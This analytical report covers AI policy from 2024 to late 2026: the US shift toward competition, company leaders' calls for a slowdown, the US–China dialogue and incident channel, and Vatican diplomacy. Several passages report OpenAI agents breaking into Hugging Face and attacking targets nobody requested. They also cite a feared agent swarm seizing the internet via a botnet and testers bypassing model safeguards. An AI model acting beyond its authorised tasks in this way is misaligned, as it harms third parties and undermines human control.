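The 2024 election best explains Washington's turn from AI safety to competition. Trump cancelled Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office, 20 January 2025. On 23 January he signed another that called for American dominance in AI and commissioned the Action Plan. Vance's speech followed within three weeks. The Republican platform had promised the previous summer to repeal Biden's order, so the decision predated the events of January.

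The French government had dropped "safety" from the summit's title by May 2024, when leaders looked forward to the "AI Action Summit" in the Seoul Declaration. That was almost six months before the American election, so the election cannot explain why France changed the subject of the summits. American rivalry with China began even earlier. Biden restricted chip sales to China in 2022, and in January 2025 his administration proposed worldwide rules on access to advanced chips, which angered allies. In June 2023, Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, was calling innovation "our north star". Biden's officials tried to pursue both safety and competition, while Trump's largely dropped the international part of the safety work.

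DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released a model on 20 January 2025 that came close to the best American ones and was much cheaper to use. American technology shares fell sharply a week later. The sell-off came after Trump's order and far too late to affect the French agenda, but DeepSeek probably did affect how officials argued. Kyle cited it in Munich, and Vance warned in Paris against cheap technology from authoritarian states. It may also have influenced the Action Plan, which called for America to have leading open models, which anyone can download and modify. In a comment on that passage, Caleb Withers, a CNAS researcher, said Chinese open models were ahead of American ones in both capability and use.

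In Europe, worry about slow growth fits the dates better than pressure from the Trump administration does. Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, warned in September 2024 that the EU was falling behind the United States in technology. Britain published its AI Opportunities Action Plan in January 2025, a week before Trump took office. Queen Mary University of London's *The UK in the AI regulation debate* questions the common view that Britain delayed its AI bill and refused to sign the Paris summit declaration mainly to please Trump. It looks for the causes within Britain. On the day Vance spoke in Paris, the European Commission announced that it would withdraw its AI liability proposal, so his speech cannot have been the reason.

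The effect of lobbying is harder to test because companies lobbied throughout. Legislators were already listening to them in 2023, when they were asking for regulation. Their requests later changed, and the timing suggests that at least some of them followed the politicians. Altman gave his "disastrous" answer more than three months after Trump cancelled the reporting rules. The companies then got some of the details they wanted. According to CSET, the Action Plan adopted many proposals from the more than 10,000 responses to a public consultation, including a version of several large companies' request for relief from differing state laws. The government also reversed its controls on sales of one Nvidia chip to China, which is hard to reconcile with a race for dominance and easier to explain by commercial pressure.

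Another possible cause is that the disasters some people had feared in 2023 had not happened by February 2025, even though companies had released many models more capable than GPT-4. This probably made officials less worried, but it was weak evidence about the risk, since most of the 2023 warnings concerned systems that did not exist yet. The British officials with the most test results saw the danger growing. Kyle reported in Munich that models had reached PhD-level scores on chemistry and biology questions for the first time in 2024, and that testers could get around the safeguards of every model they tried. If a lack of accidents made governments complacent, a serious accident should have made them more worried. The agreement on an incident channel two months after the Hugging Face break-in in July 2026 is consistent with that.

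Chinese military use of AI was a long-standing worry. It was the main official reason for the chip controls of October 2022, and Xi had told China to seize the "high ground" in core AI technologies in 2018. Britain knew this when it invited China to Bletchley. The worry therefore cannot explain why opinion turned when it did, although Vance and others could readily use it as an argument once they wanted one.

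### The case for putting competition first

The Action Plan's introduction says that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. Vance argued that authoritarian governments had stolen AI and used it to strengthen their armies, watch people and spread propaganda abroad, according to Grabien's *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris*. He said that countries buying these governments' cheap technology would be "chaining" themselves to "an authoritarian master". Supporters of the competitive approach see a democratic lead as a safety measure because it decides who will hold the most dangerous systems. The Action Plan adds that testing American models shows in advance what adversaries will have.

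However, a lead over China does not protect anyone from the leading country's own systems. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, came from OpenAI. A lead also helps safety only if someone uses part of it to be careful, and the Action Plan mostly treats the lead as something to extend. A lead of several years would leave time for thorough testing, but a lead of several months would leave little, and DeepSeek's release made the shorter estimate more plausible.

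The approach may also put off the allies it depends on. According to Chatham House's *Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025), Chinese open models appeal to governments that want control over vital technology without depending on an American supplier. Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS saw a tension between publicly calling for "dominance" and asking allies to build on American products.

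The next argument is that rivals would cheat. A government that limited its own companies could lose to one that signed the same agreement and secretly broke it. Senator Ted Cruz, who chaired the 2025 hearing, said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation" and not to burden developers with European-style rules. The 1946 negotiations support the worry about cheating, since neither side would take the first risk. This worry is a good objection to an international cap on training, because governments have no proven way to check that others are complying.

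Distrust is a much weaker objection to cooperation that needs little trust. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) reports that American and Chinese researchers work together more than researchers from any other two countries. China has been the Americans' most frequent foreign partner on AI safety papers since 2017, although Americans write most of their safety papers without foreign co-authors. A telephone line for accidents also works even if neither side trusts the other's promises about anything else.

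The fear of cheating also doesn't settle what a country should do at home. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) criticises party leaders for describing AI as a contest for national survival and then removing any restraint that might slow companies down. The United States can require companies to test their models without China's consent. Testing would cause some delay, so the disagreement is about how long the delay would be and how much harm testing would prevent. In his 2025 answer, Altman assumed that the delay would be very damaging. By then, Britain's institute had tested several models before their launch, and the companies had still released them.

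Vance also argued that restricting AI would "unfairly benefit incumbents", since small firms cannot afford the lawyers, and cited the cost of complying with the EU's data protection law. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan had raised a similar concern about the 2023 pause letter, so this is not only a conservative argument. Altman's request for licences in 2023 gave the argument some support, because new companies would find a licence harder to obtain. But in 2025 the incumbents, including OpenAI and Microsoft, asked for fewer rules. Legislators can also exempt small developers by applying rules only above a threshold of computing power, as the EU and Biden did.

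Michael Depp of CNAS thought the Action Plan's hostility to international bodies was mostly a "rhetorical doubling down", since the United States had long been sceptical of letting the UN make enforceable rules for AI. His view holds for binding treaties but fits non-binding texts less well, because the United States had signed such texts in 2023 and 2024 and helped to write some of them.

### What stopped, what shrank and what went on

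| Cooperation or rule | Response level | In 2025 | By late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China understanding that humans decide on nuclear use | Words | Dated from November 2024 | Bessent reported a wider understanding on military AI |
| US–China government talks on AI | Standing body | Lapsed after one round in May 2024 | New dialogue and incident channel |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Standing body | Shrank, as the US missed joint tests | Institutes still testing |
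| Summit texts | Non-binding commitment | Continued without the US or UK | Both signed again, with no safety promises |
| G7 code of conduct | Non-binding commitment | Continued, with company reports to the OECD | Continuing |
| US reporting rule for large models | Binding, at home only | Stopped | No federal law in its place |
| British AI bill | Binding, at home only | Postponed | Not passed |
| Council of Europe treaty | Binding | Open for signature, and the US had signed under Biden | EU ratified, US had not |

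In November 2024, after Trump had won the election, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Biden was about to leave office and could offer little more than words, but the subject suited both sides because neither wanted a machine to start a nuclear war and neither had to trust the other's laboratories. Scientists also kept up their own talks in 2025, meeting in Singapore and Shanghai.

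The turn toward competition weakened binding rules most, mainly domestic ones. The American reporting rule and the British bill were easy to drop because legislatures had not passed them, whereas the EU's AI Act was already law.

The Trump administration was more willing to cooperate with China alone than with larger groups of countries. Seven months after voting against the UN panel's members, it agreed to a standing dialogue with Beijing, its main rival in the race the Action Plan describes. Officials who distrust international regulators can still want direct talks with the one government whose AI worries them. By then, heads of AI companies were calling for a slowdown, after most had spent a year and a half asking governments mainly not to interfere.

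## Warnings from AI company leaders and the US–China talks of 2026

In September 2026, the heads of several leading AI companies asked governments to help slow AI development. Two weeks later, the United States and China set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The timing is weak evidence that the warnings brought the two governments together, because the two countries had already agreed in May to hold AI talks and neither accepted a slowdown.

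### Why insiders are unusual messengers

People who work at an AI company can study models that nobody outside has seen. In the 1940s General Groves could dismiss critics by saying they had not read the files, but that objection does not work against a researcher who has just left Anthropic. Insiders' warnings also sometimes go against their own interests. A researcher who resigns gives up a salary, and a chief executive who calls the industry's products dangerous invites lawsuits and regulation.

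A warning should count for more if the speaker would have been unlikely to give it without good reason. Suppose a listener puts the chance of some danger at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. She thinks an employee would resign and speak out 20% of the time if the danger were real and 2% if it were not. If an employee does so, her odds rise tenfold to 10 to 9, or about 53%. Now suppose the warning comes instead from a chief executive whose company would benefit from new rules. She thinks he would give it 60% of the time if the danger were real and 40% if it were not, so her odds rise only to 1.5 to 9, or about 14%.

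The first calculation gives the employee's warning too much weight, because it is valid only if the listener picked her out in advance. If a company has 2,000 staff, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of resigning in alarm over something harmless, there is about an 86% chance that at least one will. A single resignation is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, and whether the person's colleagues agree matters a great deal.

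### The September warnings

In early September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic. Coxon's post on X saying that AI could kill all of humanity by the end of the decade went viral, Forlini (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*. Coxon also said that the people building the technology privately believe this, according to Goertzel (2026) in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”*. If that is true, Coxon was not a lone dissenter, but outsiders had no way to check the claim.

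OpenAI had also changed its public position. A few days before Amodei's essay, its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote that the company wanted mandatory national safety requirements and international agreement on "when and how development should slow or stop", according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). Sixteen months earlier, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had told senators that mandatory vetting before release would be disastrous.

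On 12 September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published the most detailed proposal, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors (recursive self-improvement). The second was the July break-in at Hugging Face, where OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

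Amodei thought the 2023 proposal for a pause had made little sense, because the models of that time could not act coherently in the world and researchers would have learned little from studying them. He now thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. By "pacing" he meant giving companies enough time to make each model safe, with outsiders confirming that they had done so. His plan had three steps:

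1. Each leading company would give independent evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee. Anthropic committed to this on its own.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Some of this would need government help, because the law restricts coordination between companies.
3. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

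For the third step, he ranked possible agreements with China by difficulty, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. An agreement to test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder. The hardest would be a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, which he compared to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers but left each side able to deter the other.

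Altman called the evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would follow suit. Elon Musk backed a slowdown, as did Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis, though more cautiously. Microsoft's Satya Nadella also indicated agreement, according to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026). Altman said the two presidents could win the Nobel Peace Prize for a deal on AI safety. He also acknowledged that safety work has significant costs and would slow progress.

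Others in the industry disagreed. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, opposed a coordinated slowdown, and Jensen Huang, who then ran the chip designer Nvidia, called the risks overblown. Nvidia sells the chips used to train models, so Huang's commercial interest in speed was as clear as anyone's in caution.

### Washington and Beijing reject the idea

President Trump rejected the proposal within two days. On 14 September he wrote that the only guardrail the country needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and that "Whoever wins AI, wins!" The same day he phoned Huang, who was on stage at a conference, and told the audience over the speaker that the warnings were "a hoax". He also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". People normally find a warning more believable when it goes against the speaker's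 own interest, but Trump treated that conflict as a reason for suspicion.

In June, the Trump administration had used export control law to ban two of Anthropic's models for a couple of weeks because it feared that users could get around their cybersecurity safeguards. But Trump refused to adopt a general set of rules, particularly one the companies had proposed.

Also on 14 September, the Chinese foreign ministry's spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, called the American debate "fear-mongering" that would hamper sound global governance of AI. Forlini reported that many in China saw the calls for a slowdown as an attempt to preserve the American lead. Boris Babic, a professor at the University of Hong Kong, called Amodei's essay "self-serving editorializing" that conveniently came as Chinese models were catching up.

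On 29 September Trump hosted the heads of the leading AI companies at the White House. He and six firms signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." So Trump accepted the warnings' recommendations for companies but left out those for governments.

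### Were the companies protecting a lead?

Sceptics offered several motives for the warnings, and some of them conflict. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, suspected the companies of "regulatory capture", meaning they wanted rules that would hold back newer rivals. Trump thought the same rules would bankrupt the companies. They cannot both be right, and which is closer to the truth would depend on details such as whether the rules exempt small developers.

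Sacks also said that a company whose model enabled a damaging cyberattack could face enormous claims for damages. This is probably true, but a company fears such claims only if it thinks the attack could happen, so the accusation supports the warning more than it undermines it.

He made a better point when he told the companies to slow down on their own if their unreleased models frightened them, and to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". The usual reply is that a company slowing down alone would fall behind less careful ones, and that an agreement between competitors to slow down may break antitrust law. Altman partly conceded the point when he said OpenAI need not wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety.

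Critics who wanted more regulation were suspicious too. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse. But he noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and he questioned whether the industry should police itself. Sacks and Karpf both distrusted the companies but disagreed about what to do. Sacks concluded that governments should leave them alone, while Karpf wanted outsiders to take power away from them.

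Goertzel, an AI researcher who thinks predictions of extinction are badly wrong, suspected that the slowdown was never meant to happen and discussed Amodei's motives in terms of self-deception. Even sincere people can find it easiest to believe in the proposal that suits them, so showing that Amodei was honest would not show that he was impartial.

The Chinese suspicion has some support in the essay. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". He also repeated his view that the United States should not sell advanced chips to China. An official in Beijing could reasonably conclude that he was asking China to slow down while it was behind.

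The companies' sacrifices are better evidence of their sincerity than their statements. By November, Anthropic had started working with embedded evaluators, according to Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). OpenAI had postponed its share sale beyond 2026 while it continued its safety work. These are real sacrifices, but much smaller than delaying a new model would be.

Embedded evaluators could also make governments less reliant on warnings from people with a financial stake in AI companies. An evaluator with an access badge and a company laptop would know much of what an employee knows without owning shares in the company, so governments could ask someone other than the chief executive. But the arrangement is voluntary, so a company could end it, much as the AI laboratories were able to refuse Britain's testers access to their model weights in 2023.

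### What the two governments agreed in Washington

Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. The White House published a list of results late on the last day, and the Chinese government published its own the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts.

| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
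| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | A bilateral communication channel for AI incidents |

The two texts match almost word for word, which suggests that officials negotiated them together. According to Berkowitz, the White House also said that the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese text kept the older term. This could cause confusion because researchers use "super intelligence" much more narrowly, and an American official who warns of an "SI incident" might be referring to a faulty chatbot.

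Neither passage mentions slowing down, testing models or banning any use of AI, so the governments agreed to less than the easiest item on Amodei's list. They may not have had time to agree to more. Before the summit, Paul Triolo of the advisory firm DGA told Forlini that the two countries had not yet agreed on basics such as the role of government and which models to test.

The incident channel is the more concrete of the two results. Treasury Secretary Bessent said it should let each country quickly alert the other when one of its own models is involved in a serious incident, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). By 17 November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, what would count as an incident or what would follow an alert. A government that reports an accident also reveals a weakness,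 and without an agreed threshold its officials can always decide that an accident is not serious enough to report.

The two governments also agreed to speed up work on crisis communication between their armed forces, CBS News reported. On 29 September a Chinese spokesperson said Beijing was willing to continue exchanges through the dialogue, according to Beijing Review's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). China could therefore dismiss the companies' warnings and still want the talks.

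### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Trump warned that regulating AI could hamper innovation, while Xi said the technology should remain under human control, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). Xi had made the same point in Washington. Trump said the two countries had agreed they needed some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). This was still a change from mid-September, when he said the only guardrail was himself.

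Bessent then gave more than one version of the understanding about military decisions in a single interview, which AsiaOne quotes. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". Later he said that no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved. A drone that chooses to fire on a single truck would break the first version but perhaps not the others. According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), the understanding appeared in no written statement after the talks, so no text shows which version the presidents meant.

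On 16 November, three days before the presidents' meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies can rent. Bessent said that Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, was still the most advanced one that China could buy under licence. He also argued that an American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. He considered the military understanding unrelated to this competition over AI.

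Bessent may be right that rivals can keep the two subjects apart. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on missile limits while competing in almost everything else. But the chip controls make the harder agreements less likely, because China has little reason to accept a limit on the pace of AI development from a country that is already trying to slow China down by other means.

In November, Amodei welcomed the incident channel and again urged the United States to hold "the line on export controls". He no longer relied mainly on voluntary action, and outlined a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. The administration kept the chip controls he wanted, though it had its own reasons, including a scandal at Nvidia that autumn.

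### Britain proposes a Manchester Compact

On 30 November the British Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Like Amodei, he warned that AI might soon begin to improve itself without human direction. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use, according to the UK Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

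The G20 includes both the United States and China, so Britain would not have to decide whether to invite China, as it had to before the Bletchley summit. Human oversight is probably the easiest subject to agree on, since Xi endorses it in general and Bessent says Trump has endorsed it for military decisions. Disclosure would extend the two countries' incident channel to other governments. Independent checks will be much harder to agree on, because Trump prefers companies to audit themselves and China would be wary of foreign inspectors, as the Soviet Union was in 1946.

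In 2023, Rishi Sunak responded to expert warnings by hosting a summit and putting off legislation. Burnham has similarly indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, although a parliamentary committee called for a bill in September, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). There is a reasonable case for this, since a British law would have limited reach over the most capable models, which come from companies in other countries. However, principles can take years to negotiate, and waiting for them gives ministers a reason to do nothing at home. The Compact is not yet a commitment, and if the G20 adopts it as a set of principles, it will be a non-binding one.

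### Did the warnings cause the talks?

The record before September shows that the two governments had already planned much of the agreement, but people at the time connected it with the warnings. According to the opening of the article that quotes both governments' texts, the agreement came "after weeks of growing calls" for stricter regulation.

According to Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026), the United States and China agreed to start a new round of talks on AI safety during Trump's visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May. At the state dinner on 14 May, Trump invited Xi to visit the White House on 24 September (CSIS, *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China*, 2026). In July, five people familiar with the plans told Reuters that AI talks would take place in September and described them as an outcome of the May summit (AsiaOne, *US, China to hold AI talks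 in September, sources say*, 2026).

On 20 September, Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York, where their teams discussed a communication channel for AI concerns (eNCA, *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China as officials set stage*, 2026). Bessent said they had picked up where they "left off in Beijing" (Mueller, *US, Chinese officials talk trade, AI ahead of Xi visit*, 2026). The New York meeting was most likely the first exchange of the new dialogue, which probably explains why both governments gave a date for its "next exchange" in the same passage that announced it.

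Like the companies, both governments had their own interests, which gave them other reasons to talk. Former American officials told Chow that the talks would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese commentators claimed Washington wanted the talks because it feared losing the race, particularly after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July.

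The summit may also have partly prompted the warnings. Anyone who wanted to influence the two presidents had known since May when they would meet. Altman made his remark about the Nobel Peace Prize less than two weeks before the summit, and it was clearly about the meeting. Coxon's resignation may have been unrelated, but the summit gave the executives a good reason to speak when they did.

The summer's security incidents probably mattered more than the essays, at least for the incident channel. The July break-in at Hugging Face came two months after the Beijing summit, so it cannot explain the decision to talk. But by 7 September, five days before Amodei's essay, the United States wanted to discuss cooperation on monitoring cyberattacks directed by AI, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US, China Gear Up For Mid-September AI Safety Talks* (2026). The channel Bessent described, in which one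 government warns the other about its own models, would suit an accident like the one in July. Amodei also gave the break-in as one of his two reasons for writing, so it may have prompted both the essay and the channel.

| Result | Response level | Under way before the September warnings? |
|---|---|---|
| US–China dialogue on AI | Standing body | Yes, since May |
| Incident channel | Standing body | Partly, as cyberattacks were already on the agenda |
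| White House accord with companies | Words, at home only | Not publicly |
| Human involvement in military AI decisions | Words | Partly, as Biden and Xi had agreed on nuclear weapons in 2024 |
| Tighter chip controls | Binding rules, American only | Yes, controls date from 2022 |
| Manchester Compact | Words | Not publicly |

Neither president publicly credited the companies' warnings. Trump mocked them, and the Chinese foreign ministry criticised them. The warnings may still have had an effect, since officials may take an argument seriously in private while their leaders dismiss it. An American negotiating paper from before 20 September that cited the warnings would suggest that they did, but no such document is public.

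The warnings more plausibly influenced the White House accord. Trump summoned the companies only after their leaders had spoken out, and audits were part of what Amodei had asked for. Electoral pressure was also an influence, because the midterm elections were weeks away and Garekar found that public opinion of AI was becoming more negative.

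## The Vatican and other religious leaders in AI diplomacy

Pope Leo XIV asked governments for limits on AI four months before company heads called for a slowdown in September 2026. Critics in Washington and Beijing used the company heads' commercial interests against them, but nobody could accuse the pope of protecting a lead in AI, because the Holy See, the central government of the Catholic Church, which he heads, has no AI industry. It can still conduct diplomacy and sign treaties much as a state can.

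### What the Holy See can do that scientists cannot

More than 180 states have diplomatic relations with the Holy See, including the United States, Russia and Iran. Governments have occasionally used it as a go-between. Argentina and Chile settled a border dispute in 1984 after papal mediation, and Pope Francis helped the United States and Cuba restore relations in 2014. But the Holy See has no formal relations with China, one of the two countries that matter most for AI, because it recognises Taiwan.

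The Holy See has been a permanent observer at the UN since 1964. It can speak in the General Assembly's yearly debate, as it did in *Better Together* (Holy See Mission, 2025), but it cannot vote. It has had a similar arrangement at UNESCO, the UN's organisation for education, science and culture, since 1952 (Arocho Esteves, 2026, *At UNESCO, pope laments paradox of celebrating AI while human dignity ‘discarded’*).

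The Holy See often has a bigger role in treaty negotiations than scientists do. It had its own delegation as one of eleven non-member states that helped negotiate the Council of Europe's AI treaty, whereas a scientist might have advised a delegation.

The Catholic Church has held the Minerva Dialogues, private meetings between religious leaders and heads of AI companies, for more than a decade, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Pope's Historic Encyclical* (2026), an article by the political scientist Maryann Cusimano Love.

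### The Rome Call and Pope Francis

The Vatican's first public initiative on AI was a voluntary pledge, the Rome Call for AI Ethics. Microsoft, IBM, the UN's food agency and Italy's innovation ministry signed it in February 2020 along with the Vatican's Pontifical Academy for Life, according to Crux (2025). They endorsed six principles: transparency, inclusion, responsibility, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy.

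The Vatican then took the text to other religions. Representatives of Israel's Chief Rabbinate and of the Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace, a Muslim organisation, signed in January 2023, and the Archbishop of Canterbury signed in April 2024. In July 2024 leaders from eleven religions, including Buddhists, Hindus and Sikhs, met in Hiroshima, and more of them signed. The organisers chose the city because of the 1945 atomic bombing, and added a text on generative AI. Governments will find it hard to dismiss the agreement as one church's doctrine when rabbis, imams and Buddhist priests have also signed it.

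The Rome Call has no inspectors and no penalties, so a company loses nothing by signing. In September 2025 Microsoft, a signatory, cut off some services to an Israeli military unit because the *Guardian* had reported that the unit was using them to store Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft cited its own terms of service. The Rome Call may have helped make such conduct embarrassing, but Microsoft's decision did not depend on it.

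In his message for the World Day of Peace on 1 January 2024, Pope Francis went beyond seeking pledges and asked governments to adopt "a binding international treaty that regulates the development and use of artificial intelligence". Negotiators at the Council of Europe had been working on their own AI treaty since 2022 and finished the text that spring, so his request cannot have started that work. He also wanted a broader treaty than the Council's, which leaves out national defence.

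In June 2024 Francis became the first pope to address a G7 summit. He asked the leaders to reconsider and eventually ban lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack people without further human decision. "No machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being," he told them. In their communiqué the leaders recognised a need for rules on responsible military use of AI, but they did not endorse a ban.

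*Antiqua et nova*, a doctrinal note by two Vatican departments, followed in January 2025. It is mostly about how human intelligence differs from artificial intelligence, but its discussion of weapons takes seriously the fear that AI could threaten the survival of whole regions or of humanity. This is close to the 2023 extinction statement, though the fear in the note is about machines built to kill, and most signers of the 2023 statement were worried about AI in general.

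### Leo XIV's encyclical

Pope Leo XIV signed his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of Leo XIII's encyclical defending industrial workers. Encyclicals are among the highest forms of Catholic teaching. The day before, at a university in Rome, he had called for more oversight of military AI "so that it does not absolve humans of responsibility for their choices", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pope Leo frames AI warfare as moral challenge in Rome speech* (2026). On 25 May he presented the encyclical in person, which most popes have left to cardinals. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, was among the speakers.

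In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Pope’s Mandate on AI Is a Moral Safeguard for Our Times*, David Scheffer, a former US ambassador for war crimes issues, compares the 42,300-word text with existing international law. The requests he picks out fall under four heads:

- **War.** AI in warfare "must be subject to the most rigorous ethical constraints", partly to prevent an arms race. Leo accepted "self-defense in the strictest sense" but wrote that just war theory, the Church's old test for when a war is justified, "is now outdated". He argued that autonomous weapons make it easier to start wars.
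- **Public rules.** Governments should subject "the use of data and technology to public oversight", so that profit is not the only guide.
- **Exploitation.** Leo feared a new slavery in the digital economy, and asked for transparent supply chains, ethical checks by companies and cooperation between platforms.
- **International law.** Leo worried that the claim that "might makes right" was replacing it. Scheffer reads the encyclical as a defence of multilateral institutions and of the UN Charter.

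In his speech at the launch of the encyclical, Leo XIV said that AI "needs to be disarmed" and recalled the Church's long work for nuclear disarmament (*Presentation of the Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV*, 2026). The word "disarmed" made headlines. He explained that he meant freeing AI from the "logics" that make it a tool of domination, exclusion and death. This is much less specific than nuclear disarmament, in which governments count and dismantle warheads. As with the extinction statement, a minister could agree that AI should not be a tool of domination without changing anything.

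Some Catholics thought the encyclical was too soft. The writer Matthew Walther called it "disappointingly measured and cautious". Scheffer thought Leo wanted to shape AI and make everyone slow down and think, without attacking the technology.

### Taking the message to governments

The Pope and Vatican diplomats repeated the message to governments and international bodies over the next five months. On 5 June Leo received UNESCO's director-general, Khaled El-Enany, who also discussed AI with the Vatican's senior diplomats, according to the Holy See Press Office's *Audience with the Director General of UNESCO* (2026). At the UN's Global Dialogue in July, a Vatican representative called for "robust governance" of AI (Catholic Culture, *Vatican diplomat calls for ‘robust governance’ of AI*).

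Vatican City State's *WSIS Forum and AI for Good Global Summit 2026 Conclude in Geneva* (2026) reports that Archbishop Ettore Balestrero, the Holy See's observer in Geneva, read out a papal message that month at the AI for Good summit, which a UN agency organises. The presidents of Estonia, Iceland and Rwanda also spoke at the summit. In *Message of His Holiness Pope Leo XIV*, Leo XIV (2026) assured participants of the Holy See's "presence and openness to dialogue" but asked for no particular rule. His message to the 2025 summit was bolder. The Catholic Herald's *Artificial Intelligence challenges ‘tranquility of order’* (2025) reported that it called the effects of AI "far-reaching" and encouraged participants to establish "coordinated local and global governance of AI".

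In August, Leo urged the International Catholic Legislators Network to establish oversight of AI (Arocho Esteves, 2026) and warned that innovation could become a vehicle for "ideological or economic colonialism" (Fortune, 2026). The consultations before the Geneva dialogue showed that developing countries care more about such colonialism than most Western campaigners do, so they may listen to Leo's warning when they would not listen to warnings about runaway AI.

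Pope Leo spoke at UNESCO in Paris on 25 September, the first pope to visit its headquarters since 1980. UNESCO had held a forum on the encyclical that morning. *Pope Leo at UNESCO* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he said new technologies must not become "yet another instrument of domination and injustice", and that people now judge human lives by their efficiency. The speech offered little to campaigners for an AI treaty. In extracts published by Catholic Culture as *The future depends on respecting the dignity of the human person*, he said that peace "cannot be built by treaties alone" because it also needs justice and good will.

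This was also the wrong audience for influencing frontier AI. That same day, the White House published the results of its summit with Xi. The United States had already announced it would leave UNESCO at the end of the year.

Leo was much more specific on 30 October, when he told AI researchers at the Vatican that the "most urgent" challenge was to identify international institutions that could put ethical principles into practice (Associated Press' *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional* (2026)). He asked for international oversight, clear responsibilities and a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, according to Kathpress' *Leo XIV. drängt auf internationale Regeln für Künstliche Intelligenz*. By then, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face and the company heads had issued their warnings. Either might explain why he became more specific.

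### Other religious initiatives

Protestants have mostly worked through their own organisations. In June 2023 the central committee of the World Council of Churches, which brings together more than 350 Protestant, Orthodox and Anglican churches, issued a statement on the unregulated development of AI and urged governments to act quickly. The Southern Baptists, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, passed a resolution on AI the same month.

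Two American evangelical pastors with ties to Trump, Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, wrote directly to him in May 2025. They praised his leadership on AI and supported rapid development of useful tools, but opposed "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control". They also suggested a council to advise him on what AI should do, but the Action Plan that followed in July did not create one. Still, the experiments by Guisinger and Saunders suggest that, once the parties have taken sides on AI, conservative Christians would be more receptive to these pastors than to an unfamiliar professor.

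In the Muslim world, governments have been more prominent. ICESCO, an organisation of more than 50 mainly Muslim states, announced a Riyadh charter on AI with the Saudi government in September 2024. Like the Rome Call, it is not binding. Soka Gakkai International, a Buddhist movement from Japan, has campaigned against nuclear weapons for decades and now belongs to the coalition that wants a ban on autonomous weapons.

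### Did governments respond?

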